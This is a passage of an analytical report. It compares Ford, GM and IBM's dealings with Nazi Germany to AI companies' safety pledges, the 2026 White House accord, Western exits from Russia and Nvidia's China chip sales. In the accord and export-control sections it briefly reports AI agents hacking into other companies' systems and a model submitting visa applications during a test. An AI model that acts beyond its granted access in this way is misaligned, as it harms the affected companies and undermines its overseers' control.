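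These papers support Ford's later argument that its German managers kept the Americans badly informed, but they do not show that the Americans misunderstood the project's purpose. Robert Schmidt, a senior manager in Cologne, wrote after the war that Sorensen had sketched a military body on a standard truck chassis and promised to persuade the German high command to accept it. Schmidt had a motive to share the blame, but an engineer's letter from February 1938 also mentions the sketch. In April Sorensen went to Berlin, where he was due to meet the War Ministry, and cabled home that the plans were "turning out very satisfactory".

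In September 1938 Ford-Werke also ordered 1,000 truck cabs and platforms from the United States. Workers assembled them in Cologne, and the German army used the trucks to invade and occupy Czechoslovakia. In June 1941, when Albert wanted the German government to make him the company's wartime trustee, he and Schmidt boasted of helping the army through a "bottleneck". In 1945 he told American investigators that he had not known what the trucks were for and felt "double crossed". Albert told each audience what suited him, and neither account shows what the executives in Michigan knew when they filled the order.

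The clearest case in which Ford's German subsidiary may have influenced its conduct in America came in June 1940, when Henry Ford refused to make Rolls-Royce aircraft engines because 60% of them would go to Britain. Albert wrote in July that the refusal had greatly helped Ford-Werke avoid making war material for Germany. However, Henry Ford had opposed foreign wars for decades. He also let Ford companies in the British Empire continue their military work, and in August his American company agreed to make engines for the US government. The refusal helped the German subsidiary, but there is no good evidence that he refused for that reason.

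### When the parents lost control

Ford gradually lost influence over its German subsidiary, Ford-Werke. In 1935 Albert warned Sorensen that Ford-Werke would face full taxation if foreigners took an active part in running it, and said he had always advised the head office "not to give instructions but only advice". After April 1938, no American or British director attended a board meeting until after the war. In March 1941 Ford accepted a share issue that cut its stake from 81% to about 56%. Albert and Schmidt hoped that a smaller American holding would improve Ford-Werke's standing with officials.

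Germany froze all American assets in June 1941, and communication between Dearborn and Cologne had stopped by November. After the United States entered the war, Ford-Werke came under the Reich Commissioner for the Treatment of Enemy Property. In May 1942 a Cologne court appointed Schmidt as custodian, and the Commissioner forbade him to contact enemy shareholders without permission.

Albert had wanted that post himself. In 1941, he and Schmidt told the Commissioner that Albert had been the "moving force" behind limiting American influence since 1934. After the war, Albert said he had tried to protect his American clients' interests. Both statements may be partly true, because a local manager who keeps foreign owners at a distance can protect both their property and his own position.

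Historians disagree more sharply about General Motors. Before 1941 the company could legally dismiss Opel's directors and reject Opel's annual report. But Turner argues that its control was "at best" tenuous, because the few Americans at Opel relied on German colleagues for information and were often away for weeks on trips to New York. By 1936, he writes, they had accepted the intimidation of their workers and were trying to conceal Opel's foreign ownership.

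Bradford Snell, who gave a report to Congress in 1974, claimed that General Motors kept almost full control of Opel, its German subsidiary, for the first 11 months after the United States entered the war. The company answered that a German custodian had sole authority. *Working for the Enemy*, by Reinhold Billstein and others, rejects Snell's claim of complete control but finds evidence of General Motors' "willing collaboration" in converting Opel to arms production. According to Understanding Society, the book argues that General Motors' American executives had been eager for military contracts before the war.

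Turner's and Billstein's accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Turner mostly describes what General Motors was able to do, and Billstein mostly describes what it wanted to do. If General Motors welcomed military orders, it had no reason to test how many it could refuse. Its chairman, Alfred Sloan, wrote to a shareholder that an international business should operate "in strict business terms, without regard to the political beliefs of its management". The letter suggests that he would not have refused orders on political grounds even if General Motors had had firmer control of its German subsidiary.

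The Americans also could not claim ignorance of what the regime was like. History News Network's *Hitler's Carmaker* notes that huge crowds in New York were protesting against Nazi brutality by March 1933, and that Opel's company library was purged around the time of the public book burnings that May. These events show that General Motors could see the persecution, but they are weak evidence of how much its executives knew about Germany's military plans.

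Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that IBM's New York office knowingly supplied machines that helped German officials identify and track Jews, and that it kept control of Dehomag, its German subsidiary, during the war. IBM replied that the Nazi authorities had controlled Dehomag before and during the war, as they had hundreds of other foreign-owned companies. Dehomag leased its machines and continued to supply cards and repairs, so its staff probably knew much more about how customers used the machines than a truck maker would know about the use of its trucks. That does not establish what managers in New York knew about the machines' worst uses.

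*American Corporations and Hitler* argues that economic interest explains American companies' behaviour better than psychological factors do, including the fascination with Hitler that it attributes to IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson. Watson accepted a German decoration in 1937 and returned it in 1940, which fits either explanation. Economic interest is a plausible motive for all three companies, but it doesn't show whether they were enthusiastic or reluctant partners, since either kind would have protected the same investment.

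The documents show that Ford's executives could still say no in 1934 and 1936, and did, losing orders as a result. By 1938 they were approving military vehicles. The view that managers could do little to resist fits the years after 1939 much better than the years before.

### Forced labour

During the war Ford-Werke made about 90,000 vehicles, roughly a third of Germany's military trucks, and Opel made about 92,000 three-ton trucks between 1940 and 1944. Both companies used forced labour. The number of foreign workers in Ford-Werke's records rose from 314 in April 1942 to 1,932 in August 1944, when they were 37% of the workforce. Workers from eastern Europe lived behind barbed wire, and deductions initially took more than half their pay. From August 1944 Ford-Werke also used prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp, about 50 at a time and at least 65 in all.

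*Partners in Crime* (Washington Examiner, 2005), a review of Turner's book, reports that forced workers made up a quarter of Opel's workforce in 1944. *Forced labor and multinational corporations* (Understanding Society, 2021), drawing on Billstein's research, reports that company guards watched the civilians and prisoners of war, while the SS guarded concentration camp prisoners. Opel largely avoided using camp prisoners, whereas Daimler-Benz used them very willingly. Even when their American owners had no choice, therefore, German managers still had some.

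Simon Reich, a political scientist whom Ford hired to review its research, concluded that the American parent knew nothing of the forced labour because communication with the German subsidiary had ended before the forced labour began. The dates in Ford's report do not quite support this, because the first prisoners of war, between 100 and 200 men, arrived in Cologne in September 1940, more than a year before communication stopped. Reich's statement holds only if prisoners of war do not count as forced labourers. No letter in the collection shows that anyone in Dearborn knew about the prisoners, but two fires destroyed many of the Cologne records.

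Reich also found no complicity by Ford's American managers in the German government's "wartime effort". The word "wartime" excludes the rubber, the troop carriers and the imported trucks, all of which Ford's executives had agreed to before the war began in September 1939. But the researchers published the evidence on all three and donated most of their 98,000 pages to a public archive, so other historians can check the findings.

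### What the owners recovered

A 1942 US law let companies write off property in enemy countries against their taxes, and Ford recorded its whole investment of about $8 million as a loss. It later valued what it had recovered at $557,000, about 7% of that sum. The 1948 currency reform cut Ford's blocked dividends by 90%, to about $60,000, which Ford put towards buying out IG Farben's stake in Ford-Werke. In 1965 Ford claimed $7.05 million for war damage, and in 1967 a US commission awarded it $785,321.

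These figures make the outcome look worse than it was. Ford was still the majority owner of a working factory, which in 1946 had the largest production quota in the German motor industry. By 1953 it was making 44,009 vehicles a year, more than before the war. IBM also recovered Dehomag.

General Motors got Opel back too, and in 1951 it decided to claim Opel's wartime dividends, according to the Washington Examiner. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2005) lists Turner's chapter on the war years as "GM loses control but takes wartime profits". Although General Motors did not direct the wartime production, it was free to refuse the money from it in 1951.

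### What an early exit would have cost

Ford had its best chance to leave Germany in 1934. Ford-Werke had accumulated losses of almost RM 9 million and needed a financial reorganisation. Its total assets at the end of 1933 were only about $7.9 million before debts. Instead of leaving, the American company took direct ownership of a majority of the shares. Ford could have absorbed even a total loss, since it wrote off a similar amount in 1943 and continued to operate, though with tax relief. General Motors had more to lose by giving up Opel. By the end of the 1930s, it could have lost up to about $55 million, or $44 million if a forced sale had brought in 20% of the value.

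If Ford had left Germany, the German army could still have used the factories, because the buildings, machines and most of the staff would have stayed. A German buyer might have converted them to military production sooner. But Ford would no longer have had a reason to send rubber and copper, help plan a troop carrier or ship 1,000 trucks. An early exit would therefore mainly have denied Germany the parent company's continuing help, which was worth most before 1939.

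It is hard to find a comparable company that left. The Washington Examiner says the retailer Woolworth did, but Ford Motor Company's report casts doubt on this. It lists Woolworth among the American companies that Albert advised on their German business in the 1930s and whose interests he said he tried to protect during the war. Woolworth is also not a close comparison, because a chain of shops has less military value than a truck factory. The count of 250 American firms doesn't show how rare such exits were, because it includes only companies that still had German assets when the war began.

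## What AI companies have pledged, and how voluntary pledges have held

Unlike the interwar firms, AI companies have made many public promises since 2023, so outsiders can compare what they promised with what they did. The promises that matter most for rivalry between states are to protect model weights from theft, deny certain states access, test models for dangerous abilities, and pause if safeguards fall short.

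### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Under the terms described in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), companies would have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. They would also protect unreleased model weights through cybersecurity, safeguards against disloyal insiders and limits on staff access. None of the eight commitments covered foreign customers or pausing.

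The July version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that built no such model had no commitments to carry out. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the best one the company already had. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

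Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that defined what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was the closest the industry had come to a shared promise to pause, although each company set its own threshold. The commitments were clearly not a pact to keep technology from China, since one signatory was Zhipu, a Chinese developer that the United States added to the Entity List eight months after the summit.

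The company frameworks turn these promises into procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, and Google followed in 2024. A company typically tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the company must strengthen its protection of the weights and controls on users before going further. Promises about rival states mostly appear elsewhere, for example in Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers and Nvidia's assurances that it complies with export controls.

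| Pledge | Who can check it | Who can change it | Direct penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody has a formal role | Each company | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The public, from what companies publish | Each company, by moving its thresholds | None |
| Company frameworks | Company staff, and outsiders the company admits | The company | A fine under California law |
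| White House accord, 2026 | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | The signatories | None |

The California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. Developers may weaken the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), examines how the state is implementing the law and expects its choices to influence AI governance elsewhere. The fine alone would deter few companies. The invented company that forgoes $500 million to keep its promise would gain by breaking it even if it were certain to pay $1 million. The larger risk for a company is that a proven violation would frighten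 customers or investors.

### How well companies have complied

Wang and colleagues broke the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own publications, as of December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The team settled the rest by discussion. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because two researchers awarding points at random to about 53% of the items would still agree on about half of them.

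The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, Nvidia 50.0% and Apple 13.3%.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, which the study measured with three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, met none. Google and Amazon scored above zero but below the three leaders, so they must have met one each. The study gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the company scores, which total 8 out of a possible 48 points, or 16.7%.

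Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Such programmes matter because a spy who works for a company already has access to it. For example, Heinz Menking, who worked for a company that Alcoa partly owned, sent Germany a list of the magnesium parts in American aircraft engines.

A company could score zero without breaking a promise, because the researchers counted only public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits but never to describe their security, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models and so have little to protect. A fairer comparison covers only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Together they met 8 of 18 indicators for weight security, or 44%, compared with 74% across all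 the commitments. Even this comparison is a little unfair to Meta, which was then releasing the weights of its main models publicly.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. This suggests that companies most readily keep promises that bring in business, although secrecy could also explain the low scores on security. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody had scored them before they signed. It also had no indicator for dealings with rival states.

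The scores are almost two years old. Many companies have since published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and California requires large developers to describe how they protect their weights. A new study would therefore probably find more disclosure, but not necessarily better security.

### Revisions and escape clauses

In its first framework, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In October 2024 it added an exception allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

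In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security rules shortly before they first applied to one of its models. Its defences no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already had access to the systems that handle the model weights. The rules already excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. These two exclusions cover the methods a rival state would be most likely to use to get the weights.

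Anthropic withdrew its firm promise to pause in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going. The company also argued that no developer could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It retained a narrower promise to delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

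OpenAI added a similar escape clause in April 2025, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google describes the security levels in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that one careful developer does little good if others leave similar models exposed. In February 2025 Google also dropped a separate promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Its executives cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

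The reasoning behind these clauses is partly sound. If anyone can download a model as capable as OpenAI's, securing OpenAI's weights achieves little. The reasoning is much less convincing when the competing model is slightly less capable, because a thief would still gain from stealing the better one. The clauses also make each promise depend on the least careful developer, because one company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next a reason to do the same.

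### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The six were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX. They were under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and congressional elections were five weeks away. A poll in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

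Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers in the accord. Companies must monitor their models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team must make sure the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator must assess them. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of the layers, as Webindia123 describes them, covers stolen weights, foreign customers or pausing. The accord therefore strengthens the promise to test models but adds little to the promises most relevant to China.

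The accord originally had no dates. In early December 2026, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the six companies accepted the timetable described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had examined its models.

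Commentators on the accord disagree mainly about who should check the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

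Under the test of self-interest, an auditor makes detection more likely only if someone outside the company learns the findings. But an audit still leaves a written record that courts and investigators could later obtain, as they obtained DuPont's papers, and managers could no longer say that nobody had warned them. Internal warnings alone have already failed at least once. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

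The government has stronger tools than the accord. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. That October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes the order to an Anthropic model's submission of visa applications during a test. So an American AI company has good reason to fear its home government even when it has broken no enforceable promise. But officials can use this power for reasons unrelated to the pledges, which makes it an unreliable way to enforce them.

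Government testing before release is voluntary too. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, companies can choose to give officials access to new models for up to 30 days (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The administration completed the detailed rules in August but did not publish them. Fortune (2026) reported that the rules apparently leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. If so, they would not cover releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese companies whose models most worry US officials.

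### Anthropic's training delay

The clearest recent example of a company making a sacrifice came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had decided that the model needed better alignment and better protection for its weights than the company could then provide. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

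Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said they lead Chinese models by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

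Critics thought the delay was too small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect could be much shorter than six weeks partly because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that safety would require many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China.

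The delay is better evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices than that it keeps its promises. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its firm commitment to pause, so it probably could have gone ahead without breaking its word. It also decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume. Outsiders can now see somewhat more, because in October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

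The delay may also benefit the company. Amodei used the same essay to propose legislation, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI development among the proposal's principles. A company that has already slowed down is more convincing when it asks for a law that would slow its competitors. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might value a reputation for care. The delay still sets the company back, but these benefits would offset part of the six weeks of lost progress.

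Anthropic had made other sacrifices that year. In February it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. In April it offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and did not launch a comparable model for general use until June. OpenAI's example is weaker. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

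### Did foreign revenue influence the revisions?

None of the companies gave foreign revenue as a reason for weakening a pledge. This is weak evidence that foreign revenue played no part, because a company is unlikely to admit such a motive. Bausch and Lomb, for instance, presented its contractual duty to Zeiss as a patriotic policy.

The evidence is better in Anthropic's case. It had barred Chinese-controlled customers in September 2025, five months before it withdrew its promise to pause, so it had little Chinese revenue left to protect. Competition is a simpler explanation for the change, since a company that pauses loses customers everywhere. Politics also contributed, because the federal government had shown little interest in forcing competitors to accept the same limits. Cost probably matters most for weight security, because protecting weights against a determined state is extremely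 expensive. Competition is also consistent with the clauses at OpenAI and Google, although Google's wider Chinese business makes it harder to rule out Chinese revenue as a motive.

China influences these pledges mainly as a competitor, whereas General Electric and Standard Oil held back partly to preserve their arrangements with German partners. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An AI company with no Chinese customers can still break a promise if it fears that Chinese developers will overtake it.

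### Western companies that promised to leave Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hundreds of Western companies promised to leave Russia or cut back their business there. This case is in some ways a closer comparison than the 1930s, because the promises were public and the companies' home governments were hostile to Russia but not at war with it.

The two best-known counts of corporate withdrawals from Russia seem to contradict each other. A Yale team led by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld listed more than 1,000 companies that had announced cuts to their Russian business beyond what sanctions required. The economists Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani found that fewer than 9% of Western companies with subsidiaries in Russia had sold any of them by late November 2022.

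The counts measure different things. The Yale list relies largely on announcements and grades companies from A for a clean break to F for carrying on as before. Its total includes companies that only suspended or scaled back operations, and some that sold goods in Russia without owning anything there. Evenett and Pisani began with 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries that together owned 2,405 Russian subsidiaries. They counted a company as having divested only if it had completed the sale of at least one subsidiary, and about 120 had. The Yale total would therefore include a company that closed its shops in March 2022 and was still looking for a buyer in November, but Evenett and Pisani would not count it as having divested. The Yale team also disputed whether all the companies in Evenett and Pisani's sample were Western.

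Neither count measures the share of promises that companies kept. Evenett and Pisani included companies that had never promised to leave, while Yale counted a suspension the same as a sale. Complete exits were still few by early 2025, when the Kyiv School of Economics had recorded fewer than 500 among the more than 4,000 foreign companies it tracks, or a little over a tenth. Its sample is broader than Evenett and Pisani's, so the two percentages do not form a trend.

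Profit seems to have influenced which companies left. Those that sold subsidiaries accounted for about 15% of the staff in Evenett and Pisani's sample but only 6.5% of the profits. The most profitable businesses therefore tended to stay, as the test of self-interest would predict.

Russia also made leaving more expensive. By October 2024 a seller had to accept a discount of at least 60%, and the state required a payment of 35% of the business's market value. A seller that made this payment itself kept at most 5% of the value. In March 2022 Heineken promised to leave. It did so in August 2023, selling its Russian business for one euro and losing about €300 million. Carlsberg made the same promise and found a buyer, but the Russian government took control of its breweries in July 2023, before the sale closed. Companies that only sold products in Russia could leave much faster. Apple, which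 had no factories there, stopped sales within a week of the invasion.

The delays in Russia are therefore more relevant to companies with factories or large offices in China than to an AI developer that sells access over the internet. Such a developer can close a customer's account in a day without any foreign government's approval. It can also reopen the account just as easily, whereas Heineken would have to buy back its breweries to return to Russia.

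## Nvidia's China business and the crisis of November 2026

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI companies use to train and run their models. It signed the White House commitments and the 2026 accord, but it is not one of the laboratories that promised to protect frontier models or pause their development. Its most important assurance is that it obeys export controls. Nvidia's China ties have a fuller public record than those of any other current company, partly because a scandal in November 2026 removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 11 days and led to sworn testimony in Congress.

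### What China has been worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's annual reports give its sales to customers with billing addresses in China, including Hong Kong. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 mostly covers 2024.

| Fiscal year | China revenue | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

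Nvidia's revenue from China more than doubled over the period, but China's share of total revenue halved because sales elsewhere grew much faster. The figures probably understate Nvidia's exposure to the Chinese market. They do not count Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysian data centres, for example, and billing addresses may not show where products go. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's billings in fiscal 2025, although Nvidia shipped less than 2% of its products there.

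### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips above certain limits on computing power and connection speed. Nvidia designed slower versions, the A800 and H800, that fell just under the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. All this was lawful, but it showed that numerical limits are weak because engineers can design products to fit under them.

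In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and orders it could no longer use. That summer the administration agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and H20 sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. In October Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero. By then he was trying more to win back a market he had valued at about $50 billion a year than to protect existing revenue.

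On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, if the US government received 25% of the sales. Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) calls it Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chip. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration imposed a tariff that applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

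Under detailed rules issued in January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse H200 licences and began deciding case by case, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The department capped the volume and required customer screening, certifications about supply and independent testing in the United States. Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the committee cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. American licences reportedly came to cover nearly 900,000. Neither figure measures deliveries, because a licence does not show that Nvidia shipped any chips.

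Selling 900,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each would bring in $22.5 billion, more than Nvidia's entire China revenue in fiscal 2025. The U.S. government would receive about $5.6 billion of that. It therefore has a financial interest in the trade it regulates, whereas it had none in the interwar cartels.

### The argument over selling to China

Nvidia argues that the United States gains when other countries depend on American technology. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American products, and that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else. In 2025 he had called the export controls a failure because they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

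Some of the evidence for this comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants much tighter controls. It reports that most Chinese AI developers still rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, because the domestic alternatives are fragmented and incompatible. Developers who have written years of code for CUDA have a reason to keep buying Nvidia chips.

The argument is weak because China can buy the chips and develop its own at the same time. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". China was already steering simpler work to domestic chips and keeping the H200s for its best models. American officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Sales of 400,000 H200s would therefore have given Chinese companies about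 twice as many chips as Huawei could make that year. Huawei's best chip was also only roughly comparable to the H100, an older Nvidia product.

The committee also argues that sales to China reduce American supply, because every H200 uses memory and packaging capacity that manufacturers cannot expand quickly. Nvidia has said it never deprives American customers to serve others. Both claims could be true if American customers did not want the older H200, but making it would still use components that could have gone into newer chips.

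David Feith, a former National Security Council official, made the broader case for chip controls in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), calling them important to America's technological, economic and security advantages. Anthropic also supports chip controls, although it uses Nvidia's products.

### Lobbying

Huang made his case to politicians in person. On December 3, 2025, he met Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). Trump announced the H200 decision five days later. The timing suggests that their meeting may have influenced him, but the administration had been considering such sales for weeks and might have made the same decision without it.

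At about the same time, congressional negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chip makers to offer scarce chips to American customers before exporting them to China. Huang publicly opposed the act, although it resembled his own principle that America should come first. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused him of lobbying to kill it. His influence on the negotiators is harder to establish than his opposition.

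Some Republicans were also sceptical. Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* quotes one senator who did not blame Huang for seeking profit but said that for "objective advice" on selling to China, "he's not it". In June 2026 Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify in public about the China sales. He offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. Nvidia needs a licence for every important sale to China, so it has a much stronger reason to lobby than General Electric or Standard Oil had, since their executives could pursue their German business without asking Washington for permission.

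### How restricted chips reached Chinese companies

Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers and sell the servers to cloud providers and resellers. A smuggler can exploit this long chain by setting up a company outside China, naming a false final user, and sending the servers on to China after delivery.

American prosecutors described such a scheme in August 2025, when they charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles over ALX Solutions. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that ALX allegedly sent tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips to China, with at least 21 shipments passing through Singapore and Malaysia. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not the supposed users, made the payments, which a supplier might have noticed if it had checked who was paying. In February 2025, Singapore police had arrested nine people in another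 case, and prosecutors charged three of them.

Intermediaries also operate inside the United States. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined several of them for CBS News, and *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises the findings. RiCloud AI, a Californian unit of a Shenzhen company, has preferred access to Nvidia's chips and recently agreed to lease $120 million of Nvidia servers to a Taiwanese whisky company that earned $609,000 in profit last year. The lease is worth almost 200 times that profit, so it is reasonable to ask who will really use the servers, but this does not prove that anyone smuggled them.

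Another Californian company, Aivres, has exported $3 billion of Nvidia servers to Southeast Asia since 2024. Its parent, Inspur, is on the Entity List. The government's suspended affiliates rule targets such ownership chains. Like General Aniline's Swiss shareholders, a locally registered subsidiary can make foreign control harder for a supplier to see.

Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, at least until the November 2026 rule. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The project cost more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani previously owned. Nvidia could sell to such operators and report the revenue as coming from a country other than China.

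### Estimates of smuggling

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely, partly because they cover different periods. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and 1 million chips.

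Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Many of these could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but Nanos and colleagues calculate average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server from the Indonesian and Malaysian figures, and only AI servers cost that much. They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

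At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with eight chips each, or 220,000 chips in total. That is between a fifth and a third of the number implied by 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on private sources and on a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it. The trade figures could also overstate or understate smuggling, because some expensive servers may contain chips that Nvidia had a licence to sell, and smugglers may declare AI servers to customs as something cheaper.

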